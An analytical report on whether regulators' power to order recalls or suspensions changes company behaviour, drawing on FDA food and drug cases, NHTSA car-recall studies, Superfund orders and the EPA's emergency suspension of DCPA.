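The FDA has not explained why it did not order a recall. At a House hearing on 29 April, Representative Greg Landsman asked whether the agency had treated Raw Farm differently from other companies. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, called the decision not to order a recall "unusual", as Henderson reported. In the Los Angeles Times' *Amid E. coli outbreak, California-based Raw Farm voluntarily recalls cheddar cheese* (2026), food-safety lawyer Bill Marler said it was "completely normal" for the FDA to warn the public instead. Both descriptions are fair, because the FDA almost never orders a recall, but it is also very rare for a company to refuse one for this long.

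The critics' main suspicion concerned Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA. McAfee says Kennedy is a customer, and KFF Health News reports that McAfee has also said Kennedy recruited him to apply to be the FDA's adviser on raw milk. ProPublica reported that the previous administration was close to cracking down on the farm when President Trump took office in 2025. The ten House members called Kennedy's link to the farm a potentially concerning conflict of interest "at bare minimum".

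When a reporter asked why there was no order, a department spokesperson pointed only to the FDA's earlier public statements, according to HEAL Security's *Food Safety in America Just Hit a New Low*, a repost of an article from The Atlantic. Aaron McAfee, the farm's president, said in the article that he had heard nothing from Washington. Mark McAfee said that people acting for Kennedy had contacted him before the inauguration but not since.

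No public evidence shows that Kennedy intervened. The FDA named the farm, warned consumers, twice asked for a recall and sent inspectors, which makes a plan to protect it unlikely. The agency may have worried about losing an appeal. It had no positive test, and Raw Farm, unlike Triangle, had said it would appeal. The statute did not require a positive test, but lawyers deciding whether to defend an order would have preferred one. Without internal documents, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it held back out of caution or favouritism.

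### Which pressure worked on Raw Farm?

Mark McAfee blamed the public warning, complaining to the Los Angeles Times that the FDA only had to tell everyone it was concerned and "that is enough to have stores kick you out". If he was right, the recall resulted mainly from pressure other than the FDA's power to force one, since the agency could have issued the same warning before 2011. However, The Atlantic reported during the refusal that grocery shops were still selling the cheddar. Some retailers may have dropped it while others kept it, and only their order records would show how much business the farm was losing by 2 April.

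The farm does not seem to have feared an order much. Aaron McAfee told The Atlantic that he had invited the FDA to order a recall so that he could appeal. He may have meant it, since Raw Farm's customers already tend to distrust the FDA and an order might have hurt its reputation less than it would hurt an ordinary food company's. But if he thought an order was unlikely, he also had nothing to lose by inviting one.

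The FDA's inspection may have made an order look more likely. Raw Farm gave in while inspectors were still waiting for test results, and a positive result would have greatly strengthened the case for an order. The demands from Congress may have had a similar effect by making inaction more embarrassing for the FDA. The timing is consistent with Raw Farm fearing an order, but it is equally consistent with the company responding to lost sales.

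A better comparison is the farm's own case from February 2024, when the FDA linked its cheddar to an earlier E. coli outbreak. *FDA Demonstrates Bias Against Raw Milk in Unfounded Raw Cheese Recall*, written by a member of the family that owns the farm, says that about a dozen federal officials joined a call on 15 February, and that the FDA told the farm it could recall all its cheese voluntarily or face a mandatory recall. The farm recalled its cheese the next day.

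By the family's account, the evidence looked weaker in 2024 than in 2026. Half of the ten patients denied eating the cheese, and all the tests were negative. Yet the farm issued a recall within a day of an explicit threat in 2024, whereas in 2026 it resisted requests for at least 18 days, and no one has reported an explicit threat during that time. This is what we would expect if the threat of an order mattered.

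There are other possible reasons for the difference. Raw Farm's *Raw Cheddar Cheese* (2024) records that the farm came to regard the 2024 recall as unjustified and cancelled it after ten days, so it may have been more determined to resist the next request. It may also have expected gentler treatment from an administration led by people who liked raw milk. That second reason still concerns the threat of an order, because it means the farm thought an order was less likely in 2026. And the only detailed account of the 2024 call comes from a family with a grievance against the agency.

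The threat does not appear in FDA's annual report for fiscal year 2024, which covers that February and lists no reportable use of the recall power. If the family's account is accurate, officials can threaten an order by telephone without sending the formal letter that FDA counts in its statistics. They may have made many such calls to other companies.

### Slow recalls after 2011

The FDA's power to order food recalls, which it gained in 2011, does not seem to have made most companies act promptly. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 30 voluntary recalls from the 1,557 food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015, according to Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls, but doesn't often take mandatory route*. In these cases, companies took a median of 29 days, and an average of 57, to start a recall after the FDA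 learned that a product might be hazardous. The times ranged from nine days to 303.

The inspector general concluded that the FDA could not always ensure that firms started recalls promptly, and that some consumers became ill as a result. The agency relied mainly on voluntary recalls, so their timing depended largely on the company's willingness to act.

The auditors chose the 30 cases by judgement, not at random, and may have picked the ones that looked worst, so these figures do not describe the typical food recall. The FDA also caused part of the delay because it did not always assess hazards promptly, and companies could not respond to a request before receiving it. The audit does not compare these recalls with those before 2011, so the power could have shortened the delays and still left them long. The audit does show that having the power was not enough to make every company act quickly.

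The FDA responded by setting up a team to speed up decisions on difficult recalls. According to the inspector general, the agency was also strengthening its ability to use its power to order recalls. The Triangle order came about three months after the final report. Triangle's conduct would have justified an order at any time, but the criticism may have made officials more willing to issue one.

### Products without a general order power

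Before 2011 the FDA could order recalls of infant formula but not of other foods. It could also go to court to seize contaminated food, and it could warn the public. A warning alone could do a great deal of damage, and it could name the wrong food. In 2008, for example, the agency told consumers to avoid tomatoes it suspected of carrying salmonella and later identified serrano peppers instead. Companies therefore had strong reasons to cooperate long before the FDA could order most food recalls.

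Meat companies recall products at the request of the Department of Agriculture, which has no power to order them to. This suggests that a recall system can work without a power to order recalls. But the department can detain meat or withdraw its inspectors, without whom a plant cannot legally operate, so the example does not show how companies would behave if the regulator had no drastic power at all.

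Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, are a closer comparison. The FDA has no general power to order drug recalls, although Congress has made an exception for controlled substances such as opioids. Under that exception, set out in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360bbb–8d*, the agency can order companies to stop distributing a dangerous controlled substance after giving them a chance to consult. For most other medicines, it has to persuade the company or go to court.

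In 2013 the FDA inspected many compounding pharmacies. One in Tennessee recalled all its products six days into an inspection, and one in New Jersey did the same after three days, according to Pink Sheet (2014). But Custom Compounding Centers, in California, recalled nothing despite an inspection, a teleconference and a warning letter. Kasel and USPlabs both recalled their products within a week of receiving their formal letters that year, whereas the FDA had no such letter to send Custom Compounding Centers.

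This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the individual cases come. It suggests that other pressure is enough for most companies, but that a power to order withdrawals could reach the few that hold out. The comparison covers only a handful of companies, though, and the Californian pharmacy may have refused because the evidence against it was weaker, not because the law was different.

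Comparing the numbers of food and drug recalls would not answer this question, because any difference could come from how the FDA counts recalls rather than from how companies behave. The FDA counted the Tennessee pharmacy's withdrawal as 298 recalls and the New Jersey pharmacy's as two, although each had recalled everything it made.

### Phenformin and Elevidys

A dangerous drug can stay on the market when companies see little chance that the government will use its power to suspend it, as happened with phenformin. Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that was often fatal. In 1962 Congress gave the Secretary the power to suspend a drug's approval, but phenformin stayed on the American market into 1977, years after doctors had recognised the danger.

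In the spring of 1977 the FDA began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing approval, which could have taken a long time. In July the Secretary, Joseph Califano, declared the drug an imminent hazard and suspended its approval. The suspension took effect about three months later, so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. Doctors went to court to stop him but failed to get an injunction. The manufacturers had not given up the drug in the 15 years that the emergency power had existed, and general sales ended only when Califano used that power.

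Drug companies can point out that there has been only one suspension, and none for a long time since. The precedent shows that a Secretary can suspend a drug and win in court, but not that a Secretary is likely to do so.

Sarepta Therapeutics faced a more immediate threat in July 2025. The company sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Two patients who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped shipping the therapy for such patients in June. Another patient then died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used a similar delivery method.

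On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused and said it would continue to supply patients who could still walk, for whom it saw no new safety problem. The FDA made the refusal public the same day. On 21 July Sarepta announced that it would pause all shipments at the end of the next day. A week later the FDA allowed it to resume shipments for patients who could walk.

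Elevidys is a biological product, so the FDA could have suspended its licence by a simpler procedure than the one for phenformin. An order was a real possibility, as the suspension of the Ixchiq vaccine showed the next month. But Sarepta had other reasons to comply. Its share price had fallen by about a third on the day of the request, and some hospitals had stopped using the therapy. The FDA had also halted several of Sarepta's clinical trials and revoked a designation that could have helped the company develop further therapies.

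Sarepta said the pause was necessary to keep a productive working relationship with the FDA. It may have had a possible suspension in mind, but it also had several therapies in development and depended on the agency for many other decisions. The FDA could have put much of this pressure on Sarepta without any power to stop sales of Elevidys. The case shows that a regulator can change a company's mind quickly, but not that the emergency power caused the change.

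### How much the power adds

The table compares the cases by what the FDA did shortly before the company responded.

| Company | Last reported step by the FDA | Company's response | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasel, 2013 | Formal letter | Extended a partial recall to all affected treats | 6 days |
| USPlabs, 2013 | Formal letter with new evidence of harm | Recall | 3 days |
| Triangle, 2018 | Formal letter | None, so the FDA issued orders | No voluntary recall |
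| Raw Farm, 2024 | Explicit threat by telephone, according to the owners' family | Recall, cancelled after 10 days | 1 day |
| Sarepta, 2025 | Public request and other sanctions | Temporary pause in shipments | 3 days |
| Raw Farm, 2026 | Public warning, repeated requests and an inspection | Recall of certain batches | At least 18 days after the first request |

Three of the four companies that reportedly faced an explicit threat of an order gave in within a week. Kasel's case and Raw Farm's in 2024 are the most persuasive because each can be compared with the same company's behavior at another time. Kasel had refused a full recall for months before, and Raw Farm resisted much longer when it next received a request. An explicit threat from the FDA therefore probably makes some reluctant companies recall more of a product, or recall it sooner.

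The power probably has much less effect on each of the hundreds of other food recalls each year. Companies recalled food before 2011, when there was no general power to order recalls, and they still recall meat without one. Most also have customers and insurers who would not tolerate a refusal. But if the power changed the outcome of only one recall in 50, that would still be about eight a year at the rate of 96 recalls a quarter, far more than the three formal letters the FDA has sent since 2011. Individual cases cannot show whether the true share is higher or lower than one in 50.

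## What do studies of car recalls measure about the effect of a regulator's threat?

Car recalls are easier to study statistically than food and drug disputes because there are so many. Each recall has a date, and the records show whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, played a part. NHTSA influenced 92 of the 1,039 recalls in 2016, according to *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey of research on remote software updates. Carmakers started the other 947 based on their own findings. It is hard to work out how many recalls like these would not have happened if NHTSA had been unable to force them.

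### From a complaint to a recall order

NHTSA looks for defects in cars after they go on sale, rather than approving them beforehand. It uses complaints from drivers and the quarterly reports of deaths, injuries and property damage that carmakers must file. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh) describes how staff score each relevant complaint from 1 to 5, based on how much harm the defect could do and whether a driver could detect it. A score of 5 is grounds for a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA formally asks the carmaker for information. With lower scores, staff gather more evidence before deciding whether to open one. A more thorough engineering analysis may follow. If the carmaker announces a recall during the investigation, NHTSA may close it.

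If the carmaker does nothing, NHTSA can send it a nonbinding letter requesting a recall. Before ordering a recall, the agency must make an initial decision that the defect exists, let the company respond at a public meeting, and then make a final decision. The company can still fight the order in court.

The car studies can show whether companies respond to the chance of an order, but ordering a recall is an ordinary power, and the response to an emergency power could be quite different in size. A carmaker that refuses a request can expect a long delay before anyone forces it to act, whereas an emergency order takes effect at once. An ordered car recall also consists mostly of the same repairs as a voluntary one, so in the bargaining model L may be only slightly larger than V. Suspending a drug, by contrast, can cost its maker far more than the new label it might have agreed to.

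The labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" can also mislead. Some studies call a recall "mandatory" if NHTSA initiated it, even if the agency only investigated or made a request. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) counts a recall as voluntary only if NHTSA had not opened an investigation beforehand. But officials can also influence a carmaker before they open one. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complains in its notes on a 2015 federal audit, *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*, that much of the work happens in this earlier stage, which is not public. A recall that follows a telephone call from NHTSA may therefore be counted as voluntary.

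### Which recalls does the regulator start?

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. They found that the recalls NHTSA initiated tended to be larger and to involve older models, less dangerous defects and financially weaker companies. Carmakers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls. In Stout's *Automotive Warranty Recall Report* (2015), the recalls that NHTSA influenced were also larger, averaging about 652,000 vehicles, compared with 168,000 for those that manufacturers influenced.

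It may seem odd that the safety regulator started the less dangerous recalls. Rupp and Taylor, in *Supplemental Materials for "Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?"*, explain this with a model in which a carmaker compares the cost of repairs with the cost of compensating people for failures. Let r be the cost of repairing one car, G the share of owners who respond to a recall, p the chance that a car will fail, k the compensation for each failure, and s the chance that the company will still be solvent when claims arrive. The carmaker recalls the model if

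rG ≤ spk

Suppose a repair costs $50 and half the owners respond, so a recall costs $25 for each car sold. If one car in 2,000 will fail and each failure costs $100,000 in compensation, a company that is sure to survive expects to pay $50 per car without a recall, so it recalls the cars. A company with only a 40% chance of surviving expects to pay $20, so it won't recall cars with the same defect unless a regulator makes it.

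In the model, NHTSA can afford only a limited number of engineering studies. It leaves the most dangerous defects to the carmakers, which have good reason to investigate them anyway, and studies unsafe cars that their makers would otherwise ignore.

This explains which recalls NHTSA adds by acting itself, but it leaves out the shadow effect, the recalls that carmakers make to avoid an order. No carmaker does this in the model, because NHTSA moves first and an ordered recall costs no more than a voluntary one. Such recalls can't be identified in the statistics either, because they would be counted among those that carmakers initiated. Rupp and Taylor also had very incomplete safety records for the recalled cars, so they could not directly compare how dangerous the defects were.

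### Estimating a world without the regulator

Researchers use structural models to try to supply the missing comparison. They list what a carmaker and the regulator might care about, such as crashes, complaints and the cost of repairs, and estimate how much weight each side must have given these things to make the decisions in the data. They can then set the chance of a regulator's recall to zero in the model and calculate how often carmakers would still have acted.

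According to *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2021), Colak and Bray's working paper *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?* modelled how signs of defects in the text of complaints to NHTSA relate to the number of voluntary and mandatory recalls in the following period. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) summarises the result as showing that carmakers initiate recalls to avoid consumer complaints, not to avoid recalls ordered by the government. That would imply that the threat of an ordered recall has little effect on whether carmakers recall voluntarily. The two motives are hard to separate, though, because NHTSA usually investigates in response to complaints, and a carmaker might want fewer complaints partly to avoid an investigation.

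Singh's 2021 dissertation, *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, found that carmakers act in anticipation of the regulator. The relevant essay covers 891 recall decisions across 23 makes of car from 2003 to 2016. For each make, Singh examined whether the carmaker or NHTSA had initiated a recall in each quarter for each of seven groups of components, such as suspension and engines.

Singh first estimated the chance that NHTSA would act, given the number of complaints, crashes and other facts about the defect, and then found that carmakers started more voluntary recalls when that chance was higher. The coefficient was 6.722, which means that a rise of ten percentage points in that chance roughly doubles the odds of a voluntary recall. Singh found no significant effect in the other direction, so NHTSA did not seem to hold back when it expected a carmaker to act.

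Singh did not calculate how many recalls would disappear without NHTSA, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The data contain 9,016 combinations of make, component and quarter. NHTSA started 12% to 22% of recalls, depending on the component, so its average chance of starting one in any combination was about 1% to 2%. Reducing that chance to zero would lower the odds of a voluntary recall by about 7% to 14%. The true figure could be higher even if the model is right, because carmakers probably started many of their recalls when NHTSA was more likely than average to act.

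On this reading, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Most voluntary recalls would happen without the regulator's threat, as Colak and Bray's result suggests, but a minority would not.

The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether Singh separated the effect of fearing NHTSA from the effect of the defect itself. A serious defect makes both a carmaker and NHTSA more likely to act, so their actions would be correlated even if neither responded to the other. Singh therefore used the agency's administrative expenses, which should affect NHTSA's decisions by leaving less money for investigations but should not directly affect the carmaker's. But NHTSA has only one budget, so these expenses cannot explain why it would pursue one carmaker and not another in the same quarter. If carmakers became more cautious for some other reason in years when NHTSA had more money to investigate,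 the model could wrongly count that caution as a response to the agency.

Carmakers and NHTSA also share test results and other information that never reaches researchers. Singh warned that this could bias the estimate and described a correction, but the dissertation does not report the corrected results. It also excludes parts made by outside suppliers, which accounted for 66% of recalls, because one faulty part can affect many carmakers at once, as Takata's airbags did. Singh argued that Colak and Bray should have treated such recalls separately too. The estimate is therefore little evidence about recalls where several companies are waiting to see which of them acts first.

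Even a perfect estimate of the weights would not show what would happen without a regulator, because the data contain no period in which NHTSA did not exist. If it disappeared, drivers would lose its public complaint records, and lawyers might find it harder to bring cases or might bring more of them. A simulation that changes only the chance of an NHTSA recall leaves out these effects.

### Other reasons to recall a car

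Comparing countries avoids some of these assumptions. Geng and Shi, economists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, found that the same car models were less likely to be recalled in China than in the United States between 2004 and 2020. Fear of losing customers may not explain the gap, because Chinese buyers generally did not react to recalls and, according to Geng and Shi, earlier research found much the same of Americans. The gap might be due to American regulation, but it might also be due to American lawsuits. *Litigation's Safety Role; Auto Recalls and Beyond*, a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which defends the right to sue, cites research finding that private litigation plays a substantial part in car recalls.

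Astvansh, Wang and Wei found that carmakers made more voluntary recalls when there was more news about the safety of their products. Carmakers may also wait for a rival to go first, because a recall attracts less attention when another company has just announced one. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports University of Notre Dame research which found that recalls cluster in this way and that the waiting causes unnecessary delays.

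### How long carmakers wait

If the threat of an order works, it might make carmakers act sooner as well as more often. An earlier study by Eilert and colleagues measured delay from the day NHTSA opened an investigation, so it covered only recalls that followed an investigation, 201 in all. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy instead collected 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018, with or without an investigation, and measured delay from the day the company said it became aware of the defect. Toyota was the fastest carmaker in the earlier study, at an average of 214 days, but relatively slow by the new measure, at 429 days.

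The new measure relies on companies to report honestly when they learned of a problem. Cho and colleagues recount that General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 but did not recall the cars until 2014. The fault could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and by August 2015 investigators had linked it to 124 deaths. NHTSA had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times.

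A carmaker in that position had little reason to expect an order. Singh cites a former head of NHTSA who said the agency had only seven to nine people to review 77,000 complaints. Cho and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, how NHTSA's practice of announcing investigations can encourage cover-ups. A company may prefer not to report a defect it is unsure about if an announcement would reduce its sales.

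Researchers could test the effect of the threat more directly because NHTSA's willingness to punish carmakers changed sharply. Its civil penalties surged in 2014 and 2015 and then fell, according to *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, a commentary by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. In 2018 the only penalty was $20,000, against one car dealer. The consultancy mentions the theory that the earlier fines had scared the industry into compliance, but thinks enforcement depended more on which party was in power. If carmakers had been responding to the threat, they should have taken longer to act on comparable defects once it faded. The 2,120 recalls cover the right years for this test, though the ignition-switch scandal would complicate it.

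Most earlier research also ignored investigations that ended without a recall, which makes it hard to say what an investigation achieves. Damavandi and Astvansh have assembled records of 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between 2009 and May 2021, whatever the outcome. Researchers can use these records to compare similar complaints that did and did not lead to an investigation. The records alone do not provide an estimate of the shadow effect, because carmakers may already have acted on many of the defects that NHTSA never investigated.

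### The Jeep fuel tanks

A count of recalls also leaves out what the regulator and the carmaker agreed to. In June 2013 NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million Jeeps (Grand Cherokees from model years 1993 to 2004 and Libertys from 2002 to 2007). Their fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture them. NHTSA linked the design to 51 deaths. Chrysler publicly refused, saying the Jeeps were not defective and were as safe as comparable vehicles.

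Two weeks later, when its formal reply was due, Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.56 million of them. Dealers would fit a trailer hitch to vehicles that needed one, which Chrysler said would help in low-speed crashes, but they would not move the tanks. The remaining Jeeps, Grand Cherokees from 1999 to 2004, would get only an inspection under a separate customer-service campaign. Safety Research & Strategies' *What Do the Takata Recalls Really Mean?* criticises the hitch as a compromise and the recall for its slow start.

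NHTSA's letter probably changed Chrysler's position, since the company went from refusing any recall to accepting a partial one within two weeks. But the letter also brought publicity and could have helped people suing Chrysler, so the possibility of an order may not have been the main reason for the change. NHTSA avoided a public meeting and perhaps years in court, but in return it accepted a cheaper repair for fewer vehicles, much as the bargaining model predicts when an order is uncertain.

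In November 2014 NHTSA complained to Chrysler that dealers had completed only about 3% of the repairs. A consent order in July 2015 required the company to offer some owners more than market value to trade in their Jeeps, and to give others a financial incentive to have the repair done. This suggests that the original agreement had not got enough of the vehicles repaired or off the road. To learn whether the hitch worked, researchers would need to compare fires in similar crashes with and without it, including crashes at the higher speeds at which Chrysler had not claimed it would help.

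### More recalls and better recalls

Rupp and Taylor's study and Singh's essay both concern whether a recall happens and who starts it. Neither shows that the threat of an order makes recalls better by getting more of the dangerous cars repaired with a remedy that works. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, pointed out in *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011) that many recalled vehicles are never repaired. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, puts the average completion rate at 75%, with 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those between five and ten years old.

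In Rupp and Taylor's data, the recalls that NHTSA initiated tended to involve older models. If the recalls that carmakers make under threat also tend to involve older models, each may repair only about half the share of affected cars that a typical recall of a new model does. Rupp and Taylor also found that owners responded most to recalls for well-publicised, dangerous defects in new domestic models, which carmakers already had strong reasons to recall.

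The wider evidence that recalls improve safety is weak. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), two legal scholars, argue that recalls have had no demonstrable overall effect on vehicle safety. *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, also describes the benefits as largely unproven. But most crashes are not caused by a defect in the car, so even a recall that saved dozens of lives would be hard to see in national accident figures.

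## How do threatened orders shape consent orders and agreed shutdowns?

Chrysler signed its consent order only after its first, partial Jeep recall had gone badly. In other fields, agencies use the threat of an order to get a consent order or an agreed shutdown date from the start. The outcome depends partly on what happens if the talks fail. At hazardous waste sites, the EPA's policy is to issue the order if they do. By contrast, the maker of the weedkiller DCPA and the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could largely carry on while they negotiated.

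### Superfund cleanup orders

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually known as Superfund, to speed up the cleanup of hazardous waste sites and make polluters pay for it. A site's current and former owners and operators, and companies that arranged for waste to go there, are all liable even if they were not careless.

Judge David Tatel (2010), in *General Electric Company v. Jackson*, listed the EPA's options when a site needs cleanup. The agency can negotiate a settlement with the liable companies, or clean up the site with public money and sue them for the cost. It can also ask a federal court to make them do the work, or issue its own order requiring them to do it, known as a "unilateral administrative order".

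To issue a Superfund order, the EPA must find that there "may be" an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment, a looser test than the one for suspending a drug. The EPA must also choose a remedy, assemble the evidence for it and invite public comment, so a Superfund order usually takes longer to prepare than a food recall order. It requires a company to take action, whereas the other orders discussed so far mostly require companies to stop doing something. But like an emergency order, it binds the company before a judge has heard the company's side.

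A company that receives an order can obey it, finish the cleanup and then ask the EPA for its money back. If the company disobeys, the EPA may sue to enforce the order, or clean the site itself and sue for the cost. The company cannot challenge the order in court until the EPA either refuses to reimburse it or sues.

In 2010 the maximum fine for disobeying an EPA cleanup order was $37,500 a day. Fines could build up for as long as six years before the EPA sued, reaching about $82 million. If the EPA does the cleanup itself, the court can also award punitive damages of up to three times the cost of the work.

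An invented example shows how this changes a company's decision. Suppose a cleanup would cost $20 million, and the company thinks it has a 30% chance of persuading a court that the order was wrong. If it obeys and then sues for reimbursement, it loses $14 million on average. Without penalties, disobeying would also cost $14 million on average, but the company would pay years later, so it would disobey. Now suppose that if the company loses in court, it also has a one-in-four chance of having to pay $60 million in punitive damages. Disobeying then costs $24.5 million on average, so obeying is clearly better, even though the chance of having to pay the damages is only 17.5%.

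These risks also make it more attractive for the company to settle before the EPA issues an order. The company can bargain over the remedy and the timetable, and the two sides write the terms into a consent order or consent decree. The EPA's "enforcement first" policy, which General Electric (GE) criticised in court, is to issue an order whenever settlement talks fail. In the bargaining model, this policy puts q, the company's estimate of the chance of an order, close to one.

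### General Electric's challenge

GE had received at least 68 of these orders and was taking part in cleanups at 79 active sites where it might receive more. One cleanup covered about 200 miles of the Hudson River. Two GE factories had discharged polychlorinated biphenyls, which are probably carcinogenic, into the river until 1977. The EPA had not issued GE an order for the Hudson but had reserved the right to do so.

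In 2000 GE sued the EPA, arguing that the system violated the constitutional rule against the government taking property without due process. GE said a company had no real choice, because it had to obey an order before any judge heard its case or risk severe penalties. GE also argued that an order did damage as soon as the EPA issued it, because investors saw a large new liability. The company's share price and brand value fell and its borrowing costs rose, and GE said that winning in court years later would not undo this.

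In *General Electric Co. v. Browner*, the trial judge, John Bates (2009), called the case a broad constitutional attack on a significant environmental programme. According to Tatel's later summary of the ruling, Bates accepted that companies that disobeyed orders lost millions of dollars in brand and market value. He still upheld the system after weighing this harm against the government's interest and the risk of mistaken orders.

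GE appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost again in June 2010. Writing for the court, Tatel held that a company could disobey the order, make the EPA sue, and so get a hearing before it spent anything. The judge in that case would decide afresh whether the company was liable, and could impose penalties only if the order was proper and the company had wilfully disobeyed it without sufficient cause. Even then, the judge could decide not to impose any. The court considered this enough protection for a company with reasonable grounds for refusing.

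The court also held that the Constitution does not protect a company from market reactions to an order. It relied on a Supreme Court case about a man whose name and photograph police had put on a flyer headed "Active Shoplifters". The flyer might have hurt the man's chances of finding work, but it took away none of his legal rights. The judges thought an order that worried investors likewise took away none of a company's legal rights. In June 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear GE's case, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*.

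GE lost the legal argument, but its evidence helps explain why companies settle. In the bargaining model, damage to a company's share price and credit adds to L, the cost of an order. A company that signs a consent order may do the same cleanup with less of that damage, so L can be well above V, the cost of voluntary action. The court's ruling left the EPA free to benefit from this difference. However, GE had an interest in making the damage look large, and a negotiated cleanup can alarm investors too.

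GE's expert found that 75 of the 1,638 most recent recipients of orders, or 4.6%, had refused to comply. GE argued that so few refused because the penalties coerced the rest. Bates thought 75 refusals were enough to show that companies were not forced to comply. Tatel added that recipients might be complying because they believed the orders were generally accurate and would stand up in court.

The overall compliance rate cannot show whether companies obey because they are coerced, since they would usually obey accurate orders even if the penalties were mild. The compliance rate among recipients with a strong defence would be more informative. If nearly all of them obeyed too, coercion would be the more likely explanation.

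Either way, the EPA issues these orders often enough for companies to believe the threat. A company negotiating over a waste site can see that many others have received one, and a large company may have received several itself. The figures do not show how many companies settled to avoid an order, since they cover only those that received one. Comparing how many companies settled, and how quickly, before and after the EPA adopted its policy would give a better idea of how much the threat encourages settlement.

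### The missing study on DCPA

The threat of an emergency order was much less believable for pesticides, because the EPA had gone almost 40 years without issuing one before it suspended the weedkiller DCPA, also sold as Dacthal (EPA, 2024). AMVAC Chemical Corporation held all the American registrations for DCPA, which American growers used mainly on onions and on vegetables in the cabbage family.

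By 1999 the EPA had signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 it required AMVAC to carry out several studies, including one of the chemical's effects on thyroid hormones in developing animals. According to the emergency order in the Federal Register (2024), AMVAC submitted a preliminary report on that study in May 2021. In April 2022 the EPA gave notice that it intended to suspend the DCPA product used in manufacturing because AMVAC had still not met the demand for data. AMVAC submitted the full study that August.

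The EPA used a lesser power here than emergency suspension. The timing suggests that its notice hurried AMVAC, but the company had already done the preliminary work and might have finished the study at about the same time without it.

A daily DCPA dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses, although a dose ten times higher did not harm the mothers' thyroids. The EPA estimated that some workers who handled DCPA were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, such a disturbance in the womb can lead to low birth weight and lifelong damage to brain development and motor skills, and a pregnant worker would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

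In May 2023 the EPA published an assessment of people's exposure to DCPA. It divided the dose that had caused no harm in the rat study by the dose people were likely to receive, and wanted a result of at least 100. For people working in a field on the day of spraying, the result was between 0.08 and 5.6. Most field tasks still fell short of 100 after 30 days, but the product's label allowed workers to return after 12 hours. For people who mixed and sprayed the product, 37 of the 39 situations the EPA examined fell short even with the strongest protective equipment available.

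### From partial withdrawals to full cancellation

The EPA and AMVAC then spent about a year discussing how to reduce exposure. AMVAC cancelled a powder form of the weedkiller, which left one liquid product for most growers, and asked to end its use on turf such as golf courses and sports fields. In April 2024 it stopped selling the liquid while waiting for the EPA to approve a new label. That month, the EPA warned the public that normal use of DCPA could harm people's health, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *EPA Stops Use of Dacthal* (2024).

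AMVAC proposed a much stricter label that limited use to California and Arizona, required a 200-foot buffer around treated fields, and kept workers out of them for 10 to 21 days, depending on the task. In May the company added a ban on spraying over transplanted crops. The EPA accepted that these changes would deal with the risks to neighbours and to people who entered the fields later.

That left the workers who mixed and sprayed DCPA. With the new restrictions, their safety ratio reached 98, just short of 100, assuming each worker handled no more than a fixed amount a day. The EPA did not think it could enforce that limit because nobody would track how much each worker handled. Without the limit, the ratio fell to between 32 and 41.

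AMVAC's halt in sales had a similar weakness. The EPA could not check or enforce it, and the company could resume selling at any time. Growers could still legally use what they had already bought, under the old label. Even the turf uses that AMVAC had asked to give up in July 2023 were still legal a year later, because the EPA and the company had not agreed on the rest of the label.

The emergency order of 6 August 2024 immediately banned the sale and use of DCPA, including growers' use of existing stocks. On 28 August the EPA (2024) announced that AMVAC was voluntarily cancelling DCPA altogether. The agency planned to finalize the cancellation after a public comment period, and the company was preparing to take back unused product.

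This cancellation counts as voluntary, but AMVAC had already lost the right to sell DCPA. It could have asked for a hearing on the suspension, which the EPA expected to take about four months, and then for another on cancellation, which would have taken at least 18 months. The suspension would normally have stayed in force throughout both. AMVAC could prolong the talks before the order because the old label remained valid, but after it any delay kept the product off the market. AMVAC's decision to cancel also spared the EPA a long case that it might have lost.

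### What the delay cost in exposure

The longest delay was the nine years between the EPA's demand for the study and AMVAC's full response. Without the study, the EPA did not know how dangerous DCPA was and would have struggled to defend an emergency order in court. AMVAC therefore controlled the evidence needed to make the threat of an order credible, whether or not it delayed the study for that reason. The EPA shares the blame because it waited until 2022 to threaten the company's registration over the missing data.

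The order came another two years after the full study and almost 15 months after the EPA published its exposure assessment. During that time, pregnant women could legally do work that exposed them to doses of DCPA above the one that had affected rat fetuses. Growers could keep using old stock for about four months after AMVAC stopped selling it.

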